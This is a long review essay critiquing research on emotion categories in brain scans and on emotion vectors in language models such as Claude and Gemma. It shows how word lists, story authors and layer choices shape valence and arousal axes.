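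In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) had people wear heart sensors in daily life for about 14 days. Whenever a person's heart rhythm changed markedly while they were sitting or standing still, a phone app asked what they were feeling. People answered in their own words instead of choosing from a researcher's list, though they still relied on everyday vocabulary. Each person used between 9 and 147 different words. The researchers then grouped each person's data into clusters of similar heart activity. Each cluster contained many words, and a given word appeared in two of a person's clusters on average. One participant used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" in all four of their clusters. Some broad patterns of heart activity recurred from person to person, but they didn't correspond to particular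 emotions.

The third set of data came from Cowen and Keltner's video study. Azari and colleagues first looked for clusters in the answers to the 34 emotion words, but no number of clusters clearly fitted best. They then turned to ratings on 14 scales, such as valence, effort and safety, for clips whose top-rated emotion was one of nine common ones. These ratings formed three clusters, one of which mixed adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. All six are mostly pleasant, so this cluster looks more like a coarser division of emotions than a failure to find them.

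Azari and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch and don't choose between them. The labels may name real categories whose signal is faint compared with the effects of everything else that influences a brain or a heart, including what the person had for breakfast. Or each label may cover a varied set of instances, and the classifier may rely on something that the researchers' examples happen to share. For example, if every frightening scenario calls for running away, a classifier can succeed by detecting preparation to run, but it would fail on fear that makes a person freeze.

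To check that their clustering worked, the researchers made artificial brain scans with three clear categories, and the method found them. When they made the signal far weaker than in published brain data, the clusters still matched the categories 40 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. But the artificial scans contained only the three categories and random noise, so the test does not show whether the method would find the categories in data that also contained a larger pattern unrelated to emotion.

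### Clustering the same scans again

The most detailed comparison concerns a single experiment. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues scanned five people while they watched almost all of Cowen and Keltner's videos (*The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, 2020). The researchers could use the scans to predict the earlier viewers' ratings for all 34 emotion categories except envy, contempt and guilt.

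They then tested whether the predicted ratings could identify which of two videos a person had been watching. Ratings on the 34 categories identified the right video 82 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the 14 scales. Accuracy was still 75 per cent when they used only 14 categories to make the comparison fairer. The parts of the brain that were informative about an emotion were also similar across people.

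Horikawa and colleagues sorted each person's scans into 27 clusters. Videos that scored high for disgust or sexual desire tended to fall into a few clusters, while videos that scored high on broad dimensions were spread over many. The researchers concluded that brain responses to emotional videos form groups that match categories better than dimensions.

*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that emotion categories influenced the steps around the clustering, although the clustering used no labels. Horikawa and colleagues had kept only voxels whose activity the emotion ratings already predicted well. This selection would probably favor clusters that matched the ratings, even if the full set of voxels grouped differently. They also used 27 clusters for every participant, a number taken from Cowen and Keltner's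 earlier study, although the results were similar with 15 and 50. The ratings were averages from people other than the participants, and the main analysis counted any score above zero as a "yes", so it did not distinguish mild fear from intense fear.

Westlin and colleagues started instead from the whole brain. They reduced over a million voxels to 279 principal components, which kept at least 95 per cent of the variation. They assumed that the data formed a mixture of clusters, but they estimated the number of clusters from each person's data and did not assume that different people's brains would divide in the same way.

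The match with the emotion categories disappeared. The best number of clusters ranged from 11 to 14, and each cluster mixed videos from many categories. The researchers measured how much the clusters revealed about the ratings on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was about 0.01 for the emotion categories and 0.002 for scales such as valence and arousal, compared with 0.19 for the scanning session, which was unrelated to the videos' content. The researchers used a different formula for the session figure, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the clusters reflected the day of the scan more than the emotion.

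Westlin and colleagues reanalyzed only the clustering. They did not repeat the predictions of ratings from scans, so those results stand, along with the advantage of categories over scales.

Their evidence that each person's brain has its own stable structure is also weaker than it looks. Clusters from different people had 7.3 per cent of their videos in common on average, but this average can be low even when two people's clusters are identical. If two people had the same twelve equal clusters, each cluster would overlap completely with one of the other person's clusters and not at all with the remaining eleven, so the average would be only 8.3 per cent. Stronger evidence is that two of the five people had no cluster that overlapped by more than 40 per cent with anyone else's.

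The evidence for stable clusters is a Rand index of 0.85 between repeated fits. This index is the share of pairs of scans that are in the same cluster in both fits or in different clusters in both. Two random groupings into twelve equal clusters would also score about 0.85, because most pairs would be in different clusters both times. Unless the researchers used a version that corrects for chance, the figure doesn't show that the clusters were stable.

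The model was also large for the amount of data. With 279 components, it had to estimate nearly 40,000 quantities for each cluster, and each person supplied only 2,196 scans. The reanalysis is good evidence that the original match depended on the researchers' choices, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

### Faint signals or mistaken categories

Emotion words correspond to repeatable differences in the brain, so the labelled results are unlikely to be just a product of the labels. A classifier trained on meaningless labels would do no better than chance on new data, but these classifiers beat chance on new trials, new people and new studies. More recently, in *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (2025), people described films using 46 emotions, which reduced to eight main dimensions in brain activity. This activity was consistent across individuals and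 carried over to different films.

Success in identifying emotions from brain activity may come from differences in pleasantness, in whether other people are present or in the kind of scene that researchers regard as typical of each emotion. It therefore doesn't show that the brain sorts its activity by emotion words. In *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022), 37 people recalled angry, happy and sad events from their own lives. Their brain activity had much in common across the three emotions and little that was specific to any one.

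A failure to find matching clusters is also only weak evidence that the categories are unreal. Clustering groups data by their largest differences, which in a brain scan may come from the scanner, the picture on the screen or the person's tiredness. A small but consistent difference between fear and anger might not affect the clusters, and would be easy to miss with five participants, or 180 trials per person.

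Clustering also works poorly when the data vary gradually. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* found that reports from more than 1,000 people varied gradually, with no clear clusters even for the so-called basic emotions. If brain activity varied in the same way, the absence of clusters would be evidence against sharp boundaries between emotions, but it wouldn't show that "fear" and "anger" were useless descriptions.

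The critics have made the stronger methodological case. Above-chance accuracy shows that the data contain information about a list of emotion categories, but these comparisons show that the data can do so without clustering into those categories. However, the critics haven't produced a better taxonomy. Neither Azari and colleagues nor Westlin and colleagues could identify what their brain clusters represented, and until someone can interpret such clusters, they don't provide a rival account of emotion.

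Both sides also lack evidence about which parts of the brain are necessary for an emotion. Celeghin and colleagues note that scans show only which parts are involved, and they recommend studying patients with brain damage to learn what a person loses when a particular structure is damaged.

### From brains to language models

Some of these difficulties don't arise with a language model. In fMRI, a voxel a few millimetres wide combines the activity of a great many neurons, which the scanner measures indirectly through slow changes in blood oxygen. By contrast, a researcher can read every number a model computes for every token at every layer. Running the same text through the same model under the same conditions gives the same activations, with no variation from head movements or tiredness. The researcher can also use as many texts as the computing budget allows. If clusters in a model don't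 match a list of emotions, faulty measurement and small samples are therefore much weaker explanations than they are in brain research.

Even complete measurements can contain a small signal among larger ones. Activations vary with a text's topic, language and style, and these differences may be much bigger than the difference between fear and nervousness. A clustering algorithm could then sort the texts by topic while a probe detected fear accurately, so the disagreement that Azari and colleagues found could arise without any noise. Researchers can average out noise by scanning one person repeatedly, but running the same text through a model again adds no information. Researchers need new texts to tell whether a pattern belongs to fear or to a particular set of frightening stories.

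Researchers studying language models can make almost the same choices that Westlin and colleagues criticised in brain research. Selecting a sparse autoencoder's features by emotion words is like keeping only the voxels that the ratings predicted, so it would be unsurprising if the selected features then formed emotional groups. Fixing the number of clusters to match a list of emotions has the same effect in both fields.

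To study individual differences, researchers can compare separately trained models in place of human participants, though agreement among the models may partly reflect similar training text. They can also remove a small difference between two emotions from a model's activations and see whether its output changes, which a brain scanner does not allow.

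## How the word list and the stories shape the result

The map of emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much like Russell's circle, with valence as its main axis and arousal, roughly, as the second. The model may arrange emotions this way, but the map could also depend partly on the words the researchers chose and the stories they asked for. Other researchers have since repeated the search with other models, new stories and shorter lists, and some of the results changed a lot.

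### The search step by step

The search began with 171 words. They include all six emotions that Ekman discussed in 1992, but also "sleepy", "stubborn", "greedy" and "safe", which he would probably have classed as bodily states, traits or something else. The list is uneven. It has "afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified", "panicked" and several more words for fear, but only "disgusted" for disgust.

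Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each word on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Most topics come from everyday life, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, a traveller whose flight is delayed, or a grandmother's engagement ring found in a pawn shop. Since every emotion gets every topic, fences and engagement rings should turn up about equally often under each emotion and largely cancel out. Details that Claude adds to suit the emotion, such as a night-time setting for fear, don't cancel out.

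The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the right emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they averaged these values across its stories and subtracted the average across all 171 emotions. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

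The last step was meant to remove anything unrelated to emotion. The researchers collected activations on neutral dialogues, such as an AI helping a person with a programming task. They found the principal components that accounted for half the variation in those activations and removed them from every emotion vector. The main findings held without this step, though the measurements were noisier.

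In a principal component analysis of the 171 vectors, the first component explained 26 per cent of the variation and the second explained 15 per cent. Fear and panic lay at one end of the first component, and joy and optimism at the other. The second separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. For 45 of the words, the researchers had ratings from an earlier study of people. The first component had a correlation of 0.81 with the valence ratings, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings. In some layers, arousal was spread across the second and third components.

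Sofroniew and colleagues don't find any of this surprising, and treat it as a check that the vectors contain meaningful information about emotion. Even if the two components are valence and arousal, they leave 59 per cent of the variation among the 171 vectors unexplained.

### What follows from the list alone

After the researchers subtract the overall average, the vectors add up to zero, so each must point at least partly away from some of the others. If the list had only two words, their vectors would be exact opposites, even if the words were "afraid" and "scared." Some emotions were therefore bound to oppose each other, but it is still informative that joy and sadness do while joy and excitement don't.

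The list can also determine the axes. Suppose a model represents each emotion by only two numbers, its valence and its arousal. One researcher chooses four words that differ mainly in valence, at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The variance along an axis is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 9 for valence and 1 for arousal. The first component is therefore valence, with 90 per cent of the variance. Another researcher chooses four words that differ mainly in arousal, at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and finds that the first component is arousal, also with 90 per cent of the variance.

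If they pool their lists, the variance is 5 along every line through the centre. The computer still returns a first component, but its direction is arbitrary.

| List | Variance of valence | Variance of arousal | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (±3, ±1) | 9 | 1 | Valence, 90% |
| (±1, ±3) | 1 | 9 | Arousal, 90% |
| Both lists pooled | 5 | 5 | None preferred |
| Pooled list plus (3, 3) and (−3, −3) | 5.8 | 5.8 | A diagonal, 66% |

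The model is the same in every row, but in the last one the researchers have added two words to the pooled list, say "ecstatic" at (3, 3) and "depressed" at (−3, −3). The first component now runs diagonally, from unpleasant and calm to pleasant and activated. Its correlation with valence is 0.81, the same as in Claude, but its correlation with arousal is also 0.81. To show that an axis is valence, researchers therefore need to check that it is largely unrelated to arousal as well as highly correlated with valence.

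The number of words for each emotion also affects the result. If disgust had its own axis, with "disgusted" at 3 units and every other word at zero, the variance along that axis would be 0.98 in a list of eight words but 0.05 in a list of 171. In the longer list, the axis would rank low among the components, however sharply the model separated disgust from everything else. Adding ten synonyms for disgust would raise its rank. Principal component analysis ranks a difference higher when it involves many of the listed words, and nearly all emotion words differ in pleasantness. This puts basic-emotion theory at a disadvantage, because a category that the theory treats as fundamental may have only one word on the list.

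### The same search in another model

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the search in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Hollowell kept the 171 words, the 100 topics, the wording of the story prompt, the averaging from the 50th token and the removal of neutral components. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. In one of the other two, a character meant to be perplexed came across as guilty.

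The result was very similar. The first two components explained 26.7 and 13.4 per cent of the variation and correlated with valence and arousal at 0.72 and 0.67 respectively. Only 45 words had ratings, so the 95 per cent intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal), and the differences from Claude could easily be chance. Hollowell also ran the check that the diagonal example shows is needed, and found that the first component correlated with arousal at only −0.13 and the second with valence at −0.02.

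This is good evidence that the map doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Claude's activations or on training a model to be an assistant. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the list and the stories, because both searches used the same words and stories by the same author. Hollowell therefore describes the map only as showing how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

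Hollowell did test the list separately, by recalculating the principal components from fewer words. With only the 45 rated words, arousal was no longer on the second component. With random sets of 27 words, it was missing from the second component about two times in three. Across these 27-word sets, the median correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43, and the middle half of the sets ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. Since all the sets were the same size and came from the same vectors, that range is due entirely to which words were in them. Depending on the 27 words used, a researcher could have reported an arousal axis nearly as clear as the one in the full list, or almost none.

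Valence was stable across lists of different sizes, probably because the first component in Gemma explains twice as much variation as the second. The second and third components explain 13.4 and 11.6 per cent, which is close to the tie in the pooled list. When two components are nearly tied, adding a few words to the list can rotate both axes.

A similar pattern appears across layers. In the first half of the model, the correlation between the second component and arousal changes sign more than once, and it becomes steadily positive only from layer 27 of 46. At layer 26, the second component alone had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the second and third components reached 0.71. The activations already contained information about arousal, but it was split between the two components. Nobody has yet established what else the third component contains.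 Hollowell suggests testing whether it is dominance, the feeling of being in control.

Hollowell had decided that an axis counts as replicated only if it stays in place when the list length and the layer change. Arousal therefore doesn't count, even though 0.67 is almost exactly the original figure. The rule is strict but reasonable, because if arousal is one of the two main axes along which a model arranges emotions, it shouldn't disappear when some words are left out.

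In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant half of the first component because the researchers listed more unpleasant words than pleasant ones, not because the model's representation of emotion leans towards the unpleasant. Hollowell compared the positions with human ratings of 161 of the words. The ratings alone predicted that 101 of these would fall on the unpleasant side, and only 88 did.

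### An apparent disagreement about arousal

List length helps explain why Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker arousal axis in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They studied three models from the Llama and Qwen families, using GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of the comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. They reached 0.87 for arousal only by fitting a weighted combination of several components to the arousal scores.

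Hollowell found much the same pattern in Gemma. The arousal axis was weak with 27 words, but a fitted combination of components from the full list had a correlation of 0.89 with arousal. Hollowell also ruled out the removal of neutral components and the choice of human ratings as explanations. The second component's correlation with arousal was still 0.62 when neutral components were not removed, and 0.64 when Hollowell used the same human ratings as Sun and colleagues. A short word list is therefore enough to produce a result like that of Sun and colleagues.

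It may not be the only cause. The 27 labels in GoEmotions are not a random sample of Hollowell's words, and people wrote the comments for other people, without instructions to convey an emotion. Sun and colleagues also read the activations at a single token instead of averaging over a whole text. The agreement about valence is more impressive because it held across different words, texts, models and ways of reading the activations.

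### What the stories contain

Claude received a prompt to write a story about a character feeling a named emotion. The story could not contain the emotion word or any direct synonym. It had to convey the emotion through the situation and the character's behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts.

The ban on the emotion word is sensible, because the vector might otherwise reflect only the word itself. But a writer who has to make fear unmistakable in one paragraph without naming it will probably describe a pounding heart and shaking hands. The prompt asks for such bodily signs, and the fear would be harder to recognise without them. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that their probes may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. Hollowell found that 298 of 300 stories were clear, which is reassuring about the labels, but clear stories are also likely to be typical.

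Basic-emotion theorists and constructionists disagree about how much instances of fear have in common, so the choice of stories matters. If the stories are mostly about students who tremble before an exam, and seldom about those who sit still or make jokes, the instances of fear in them will be more alike than those in people's lives. Averaging then hides most of the remaining variety. The resulting vector can't show whether the model treats fear as a single kind of thing, because the researchers asked for stories that would make it look like one.

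The topics also narrow the range. Hardly any involve immediate physical danger, and being stuck in a lift for three hours is about as close as they get. The fear in the stories is therefore likely to resemble worry about a pension more than the jolt of losing one's footing. Scarantino and Griffiths would want to distinguish the two, but a single "afraid" vector mixes them in whatever proportion the stories contain. Each story is also assigned only one emotion, so the design does not allow for a character who is proud and ashamed at once.

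The format of the texts seems to matter less. Sofroniew and colleagues got similar results when they computed vectors from dialogues instead of stories. The vectors from the stories also responded to emotional passages in unrelated documents, so they must have captured something more general than the style of the stories.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps track of a character's emotion even when the character is hiding it or talking about something else. They wrote dialogues of five kinds and trained a probe on them to tell 15 emotions apart. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the dialogues. The usual test on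 unseen examples didn't reveal the problem, because those examples were produced in the same way as the training dialogues.

### Changing the author of the stories

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested the effect of the stories directly. They used two fairly small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, following almost the same prompt as Claude's, and then both models read both sets of stories. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the reader from that of the writer.

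The first component correlated strongly with valence in all four combinations, at least in the best layer. The second component's correlation with arousal depended on who had written the stories.

| Model reading the stories | Author of the stories | Valence, best layer | Arousal, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
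| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Apertus showed a much clearer arousal axis on the Gemma stories than on its own. The difference must therefore come from something in the texts, not from each model being better at reading its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the Gemma stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but they haven't checked this. If they are right, the arousal axis depends on how well the model writing the stories follows the instruction to describe bodily sensations.

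Apertus's stories are also longer, averaging about 215 words to Gemma's 144. Both sets are very small beside Claude's 1,200 stories per emotion. Each set covers 100 topics, but an emotion with nine stories can appear with at most nine of them. Topics therefore don't cancel out as they do in the original design, and some of the difference between two emotion vectors may come from topics, such as a fence or a delayed flight, rather than from the emotions. This could be one reason even the better arousal figures fall short of the 0.67 that Hollowell found. It can't easily explain the gap between the two sets, because they are equally small.

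The valence figures are also less secure than they look, because they come from the best of 31 layers in one model and 40 in the other. In Apertus, valence appears on the first component only in the later layers and mostly stays there. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation on the Gemma stories falls from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and does not return to its earlier level. At layer 28 of 42, two-thirds of the way through as in the Claude study, it is 0.10 on the Gemma stories and 0.02 on the Apertus stories. A researcher who copied that study's choice of layer would have reported that Gemma-4-E4B has no valence axis.

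At layer 17 of Gemma-4-E4B, valence is no longer the first component, but the information about it is probably still present, as Van der Ben and colleagues conclude. The overall arrangement of the 171 vectors changes only gradually from layer to layer, with no break at that point. If the information is still there, some other difference among the emotions has become larger and replaced valence as the first component, as happened in the example when the second researcher chose the words.

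### Other settings

A search for emotions involves many smaller decisions, such as which token to read and what to subtract. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) examines how much these decisions matter. To measure how well two maps agree, Jeong takes the 210 pairs formed by 21 emotions, ranks them from most to least similar in each map, and correlates the two rankings. A score of 1 means the maps order the pairs identically, and a score near 0 means the rankings are almost unrelated.

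When Jeong applied one procedure to models from five families, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. All the models read the same short passages about the same 21 emotions. But when Jeong kept the model fixed and changed eight settings together, agreement almost vanished. The score was 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. In this part of the study, the models wrote the texts themselves. The eight settings were:

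- the number of prompts
- the number of texts for each prompt
- whether the model chose its words partly at random
- the maximum length of a text
- the token at which Jeong read the activations
- the layer
- whether the prompt used the format of a chat
- the baseline that Jeong subtracted.

Two maps of the same model made with different procedures can therefore have less in common than maps of two different models made with the same procedure. When researchers compare published results without matching the procedures, the differences they find may come from the procedures rather than the models. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a map doesn't depend on the procedure, since models that go through the same procedure may agree partly because of it.

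However, the scores near zero probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary technical choices. One version used five prompts with ten texts each, while the other used one prompt and one text. In the larger version, the model always chose the most likely next word, so the ten texts for each prompt were probably identical. If so, the comparison is between about five different texts per emotion and one. A vector from a single text also reflects that text's incidental details, so two maps can differ simply because one is mostly noise. Jeong didn't vary the eight settings one at a time, and says that this remains to be done. The paper also describes the numerical precision of one version inconsistently, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

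Jeong also found that numerical precision affects the maps. When a model stored its numbers in a coarser form to save memory, with all eight settings unchanged, the agreement between its old and new maps was 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Coarser numbers can change what a model writes as well as its activations, so differences in the texts may again explain some of the disagreement. Agreement should be much better when every model reads the same 1,200 stories per emotion, as Hollowell's close match with the Claude study suggests.

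### Texts built on a stated taxonomy

Researchers can deal with the influence of a taxonomy by choosing one openly and limiting their conclusions to it. Keeman (2026) does this in *AIPsy-Affect*, a set of 480 texts for testing language models. Its categories are the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight primary emotions in their intense forms: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Keeman states that the set doesn't represent Ekman's six emotions, the dimensional account or appraisal theories, and that researchers shouldn't extend its results to them.

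The set contains 192 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, each with a neutral counterpart. In one scene, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the father looks at the same kind of statement and sees that the fund has grown by four per cent. The people, objects and length stay nearly the same, so a difference in a model's activations can't come from a word like "furious" and is unlikely to come from the mention of money or a brother. Another 48 texts vividly describe things with nothing emotional at stake, such as a lathe cutting brass, so that researchers can check that a probe isn't responding to vivid writing.

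Each emotion appears in six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. This variety helps separate an emotion from its circumstances, as the range of topics does in the Claude study. Keeman used only three kinds in an earlier version, and considered that too few to tell whether a feature responded to rage or to financial betrayal.

Keeman also ran the scenes through an ordinary program for classifying emotion in text. It rated the emotional scenes as more emotional than the neutral ones, but named the right emotion only 5.2 per cent of the time, below the 14.3 per cent expected by chance. On texts that contained emotion words, it was right 82.5 per cent of the time. Keeman concludes that the program could detect that a scene was emotional but not which emotion it conveyed. Some of the failure may have occurred because the program's seven classes don't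 match Keeman's eight emotions one to one. The program has no class for vigilance, so it could not label vigilance scenes correctly.

In an earlier study of six language models, Keeman found that probes could separate emotional from neutral scenes perfectly, even when the scenes contained no emotion words. The probes could also tell eight emotions apart, with accuracy only 1 to 7 per cent lower than on texts that named the emotions. The models' activations thus contain information about the eight categories that doesn't depend on the words for them. But a probe trained on eight labels can't show whether eight is the right number, and texts built around another theorist's categories might have worked just as well.

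Sofroniew and colleagues' story prompt banned the assigned emotion word and its direct synonyms, and Hollowell found no story in the sample of 300 that used its own emotion word. Keeman is therefore unfair to include these stories in the claim that existing collections of texts all mark the emotion with a word. But the ban covers only the assigned emotion, so a story about "nervous" could still mention panic. Keeman's use of neutral counterparts is a more important difference. The Claude study compares each emotion with the average of the other 170, so its vectors show how fear differs from other emotions on the list. Keeman's pairs show how a frightening scene differs from the same scene without the fear, which doesn't depend on a word list.

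### Which results hold up

The most robust result is that valence dominates the first component. This held with lists of 171 and 27 words, in stories by three models and Reddit comments by people, and in models from several companies. The main exception is the later part of Gemma-4-E4B. But all of these lists contained many clearly pleasant and many clearly unpleasant words. None of the studies tried a list on which pleasantness hardly varied, such as one of only words for fear, anger, disgust and sadness. With such a list, valence would almost certainly no longer dominate the first component, and the same would be true for people. The evidence supports the claim that these models represent pleasantness and that pleasantness separates common emotion words more than anything else does.

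Arousal is a less reliable finding. Models represent something that corresponds to it, since fitted combinations of components recover it well in both Gemma and Llama. But whether it appears as the second axis depends on the number and choice of words, the layer, and who wrote the stories. Russell's circle needs both axes, so the resemblance to it depends partly on the researchers' choices.

The exact percentages of variation and the number of emotions on each side of the map are even weaker evidence about a model, because both depend on the word list. Claude and Gemma gave nearly the same percentages for the same list, but removing half of the synonyms for fear would change them.

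Words with similar meanings stayed close together when Hollowell changed the model. The similarity between the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" in Gemma was 0.987, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The procedure still returned a vector for each because both words are on the list. Counting vectors would therefore make fear seem to consist of a dozen or more separate concepts, though the model may hardly distinguish some of them.

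## What agreement with human emotion ratings shows

Researchers call the main axis of a model's emotion map "valence" because it agrees with people's ratings of emotion words. For Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues used ratings published in 1977 by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, who had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms for pleasure, arousal and dominance. Forty-five of those terms are also on the list of 171.

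Researchers measure the agreement as a correlation. It is 1 if the ratings and the words' positions on an axis fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if a straight line can't predict one from the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight line accounts for. Claude's correlation of 0.81 for valence therefore means that the words' positions account for about two-thirds of the variation in the pleasure ratings. For arousal, the correlation is 0.66, so they account for less than half.

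Newer collections of ratings cover many more words. Hollowell compared the arousal axis of Gemma 2 27B with two of them as well as with the 1977 ratings.

| Ratings | Words rated | Words shared with the list of 171 | Arousal correlation in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian, 1977 | 151 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Warriner and colleagues, 2013 | 13,915 | 126 | 0.50 |
| NRC-VAD, 2025 version | 44,728 | 161 | 0.64 |

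Every row uses the same model and emotion vectors, so differences between rows come from the ratings and the words they cover.

The rating scales come from research on the meaning of words in general. In work published in 1957, the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate many kinds of words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or strong and weak. Three dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings: evaluation, potency and activity. Mehrabian and Russell adopted these dimensions in 1974 and called the corresponding emotional responses pleasure, dominance and arousal. A system that has learned what words mean should therefore do fairly well on these scales, whatever else it has learned about emotions.

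### What the ratings can't measure

A rating scale gives each word a position on a line, which suits the dimensional account. But a high correlation doesn't show that a model represents pleasantness as a matter of degree. Suppose people rate three pleasant words 6, 7 and 8 out of 9 and three unpleasant ones 2, 3 and 4, while a model gives every pleasant word +1 and every unpleasant word −1. The model's correlation with the ratings is still 0.93, which is higher than Claude's.

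A similar effect may have influenced the comparison between Claude and Gemma. In the published plot for Claude, a visible gap separates the most pleasant emotions from the rest. In Gemma, the pleasant emotions blend gradually into one another. Hollowell thinks the gap, which makes Claude's map less continuous, partly explains why Claude's valence correlation is higher than Gemma's 0.72, although this is an interpretation of the figure, not a measurement.

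The choice of scales also affects what researchers look for. The 1977 ratings include dominance, but neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Hollowell tested for it, even though it separates the frightened student from the angry one. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a study of a robot face that takes its expressions from a language model, looked for dominance and found it. The study built three axes in a small Qwen model, each from lists of words for the two ends of a dimension. When those words were Chinese, the axes had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.82 for valence, 0.80 for arousal and 0.70 for dominance. The English test words were grouped by the dimension that stood out most in each, so the correlations might well be lower for ordinary words.

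No equivalent score exists for constructionism, and agreement with word ratings can't substitute for one. Constructionists expect instances of fear to differ from one another, but these collections give "afraid" a single average rating. To test a model against that expectation, researchers would need ratings of many episodes of fear, each in its context, and would have to compare how widely the episodes vary for people and for the model.

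### How much comes from words alone

Sofroniew and colleagues say a much simpler system might produce a similar map. They suggest applying an embeddings model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to their stories or even to the emotion words themselves. Hollowell ran a version of this test with Gemma's own embeddings.

Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding of "shaking" is the same whether a character is shaking with fear or shaking hands. For the 205,200 stories, Hollowell averaged these embeddings instead of the activations, then computed the emotion vectors in the usual way. The averages ignore word order and everything the layers compute from context.

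| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, first component | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal, second component | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Much of the map is therefore present before the model has processed a sentence. The embeddings account for 23 per cent of the variation in the pleasure ratings, and layer 31 accounts for 52 per cent. Across all pairs of emotions, the similarities computed from the embeddings also closely resemble those at layer 31, with a score of 0.88 where 1 would mean an identical pattern. (The embeddings are not free of learning, since the model acquired them in training from the company that words keep.)

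The result for arousal is very different, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build arousal for itself. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because the 0.18 describes only the second component, and information about arousal can lie elsewhere, as it did in Gemma when the word list was short. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) looked for the three dimensions in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings computed from how often words occur near each other. The study fitted a direction to the Warriner ratings for each dimension instead of taking the leading components. The fitted directions had correlations of 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. Even these simple embeddings contain a fair amount of information about arousal, but a researcher has to use the ratings to find it.

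Arousal is still harder than valence to read from a single word. Sun and colleagues derived their two axes from Reddit comments and then placed 44,728 single words on them. The correlation with human ratings reached 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They argue that arousal depends on the situation. "Surprise", for example, could describe a birthday party or a burglary. The explanation is plausible, but comparing embeddings with later layers can't confirm it, because the two differ in many ways besides the model's grasp of situations.

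Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the whole procedure on the small, medium and large versions of Gemma 2, each before and after training to follow instructions. The valence correlation stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, while the arousal correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. In the embeddings, the valence score was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all six models, and the arousal score was never high enough to rule out chance. This contrast held under four other choices of human ratings.

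In the four smaller models, the valence correlation in the embeddings was close to zero until Hollowell removed the components found in neutral dialogues, so its early appearance in those models depends on that step. The rise in the arousal correlation with model size is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Two-thirds of the way through the smallest base model's 26 layers is 17.33, and the model scored 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Rounding up instead of down would have removed almost all of the difference between the smallest and largest base models.

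### Two other maps

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) describe the emotion space differently in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. They used neutral sentences that also appear in several emotional versions, averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over each sentence, and found the components that captured the most variation. They called the first four components valence, dominance, approach or avoidance, and arousal, in that order.

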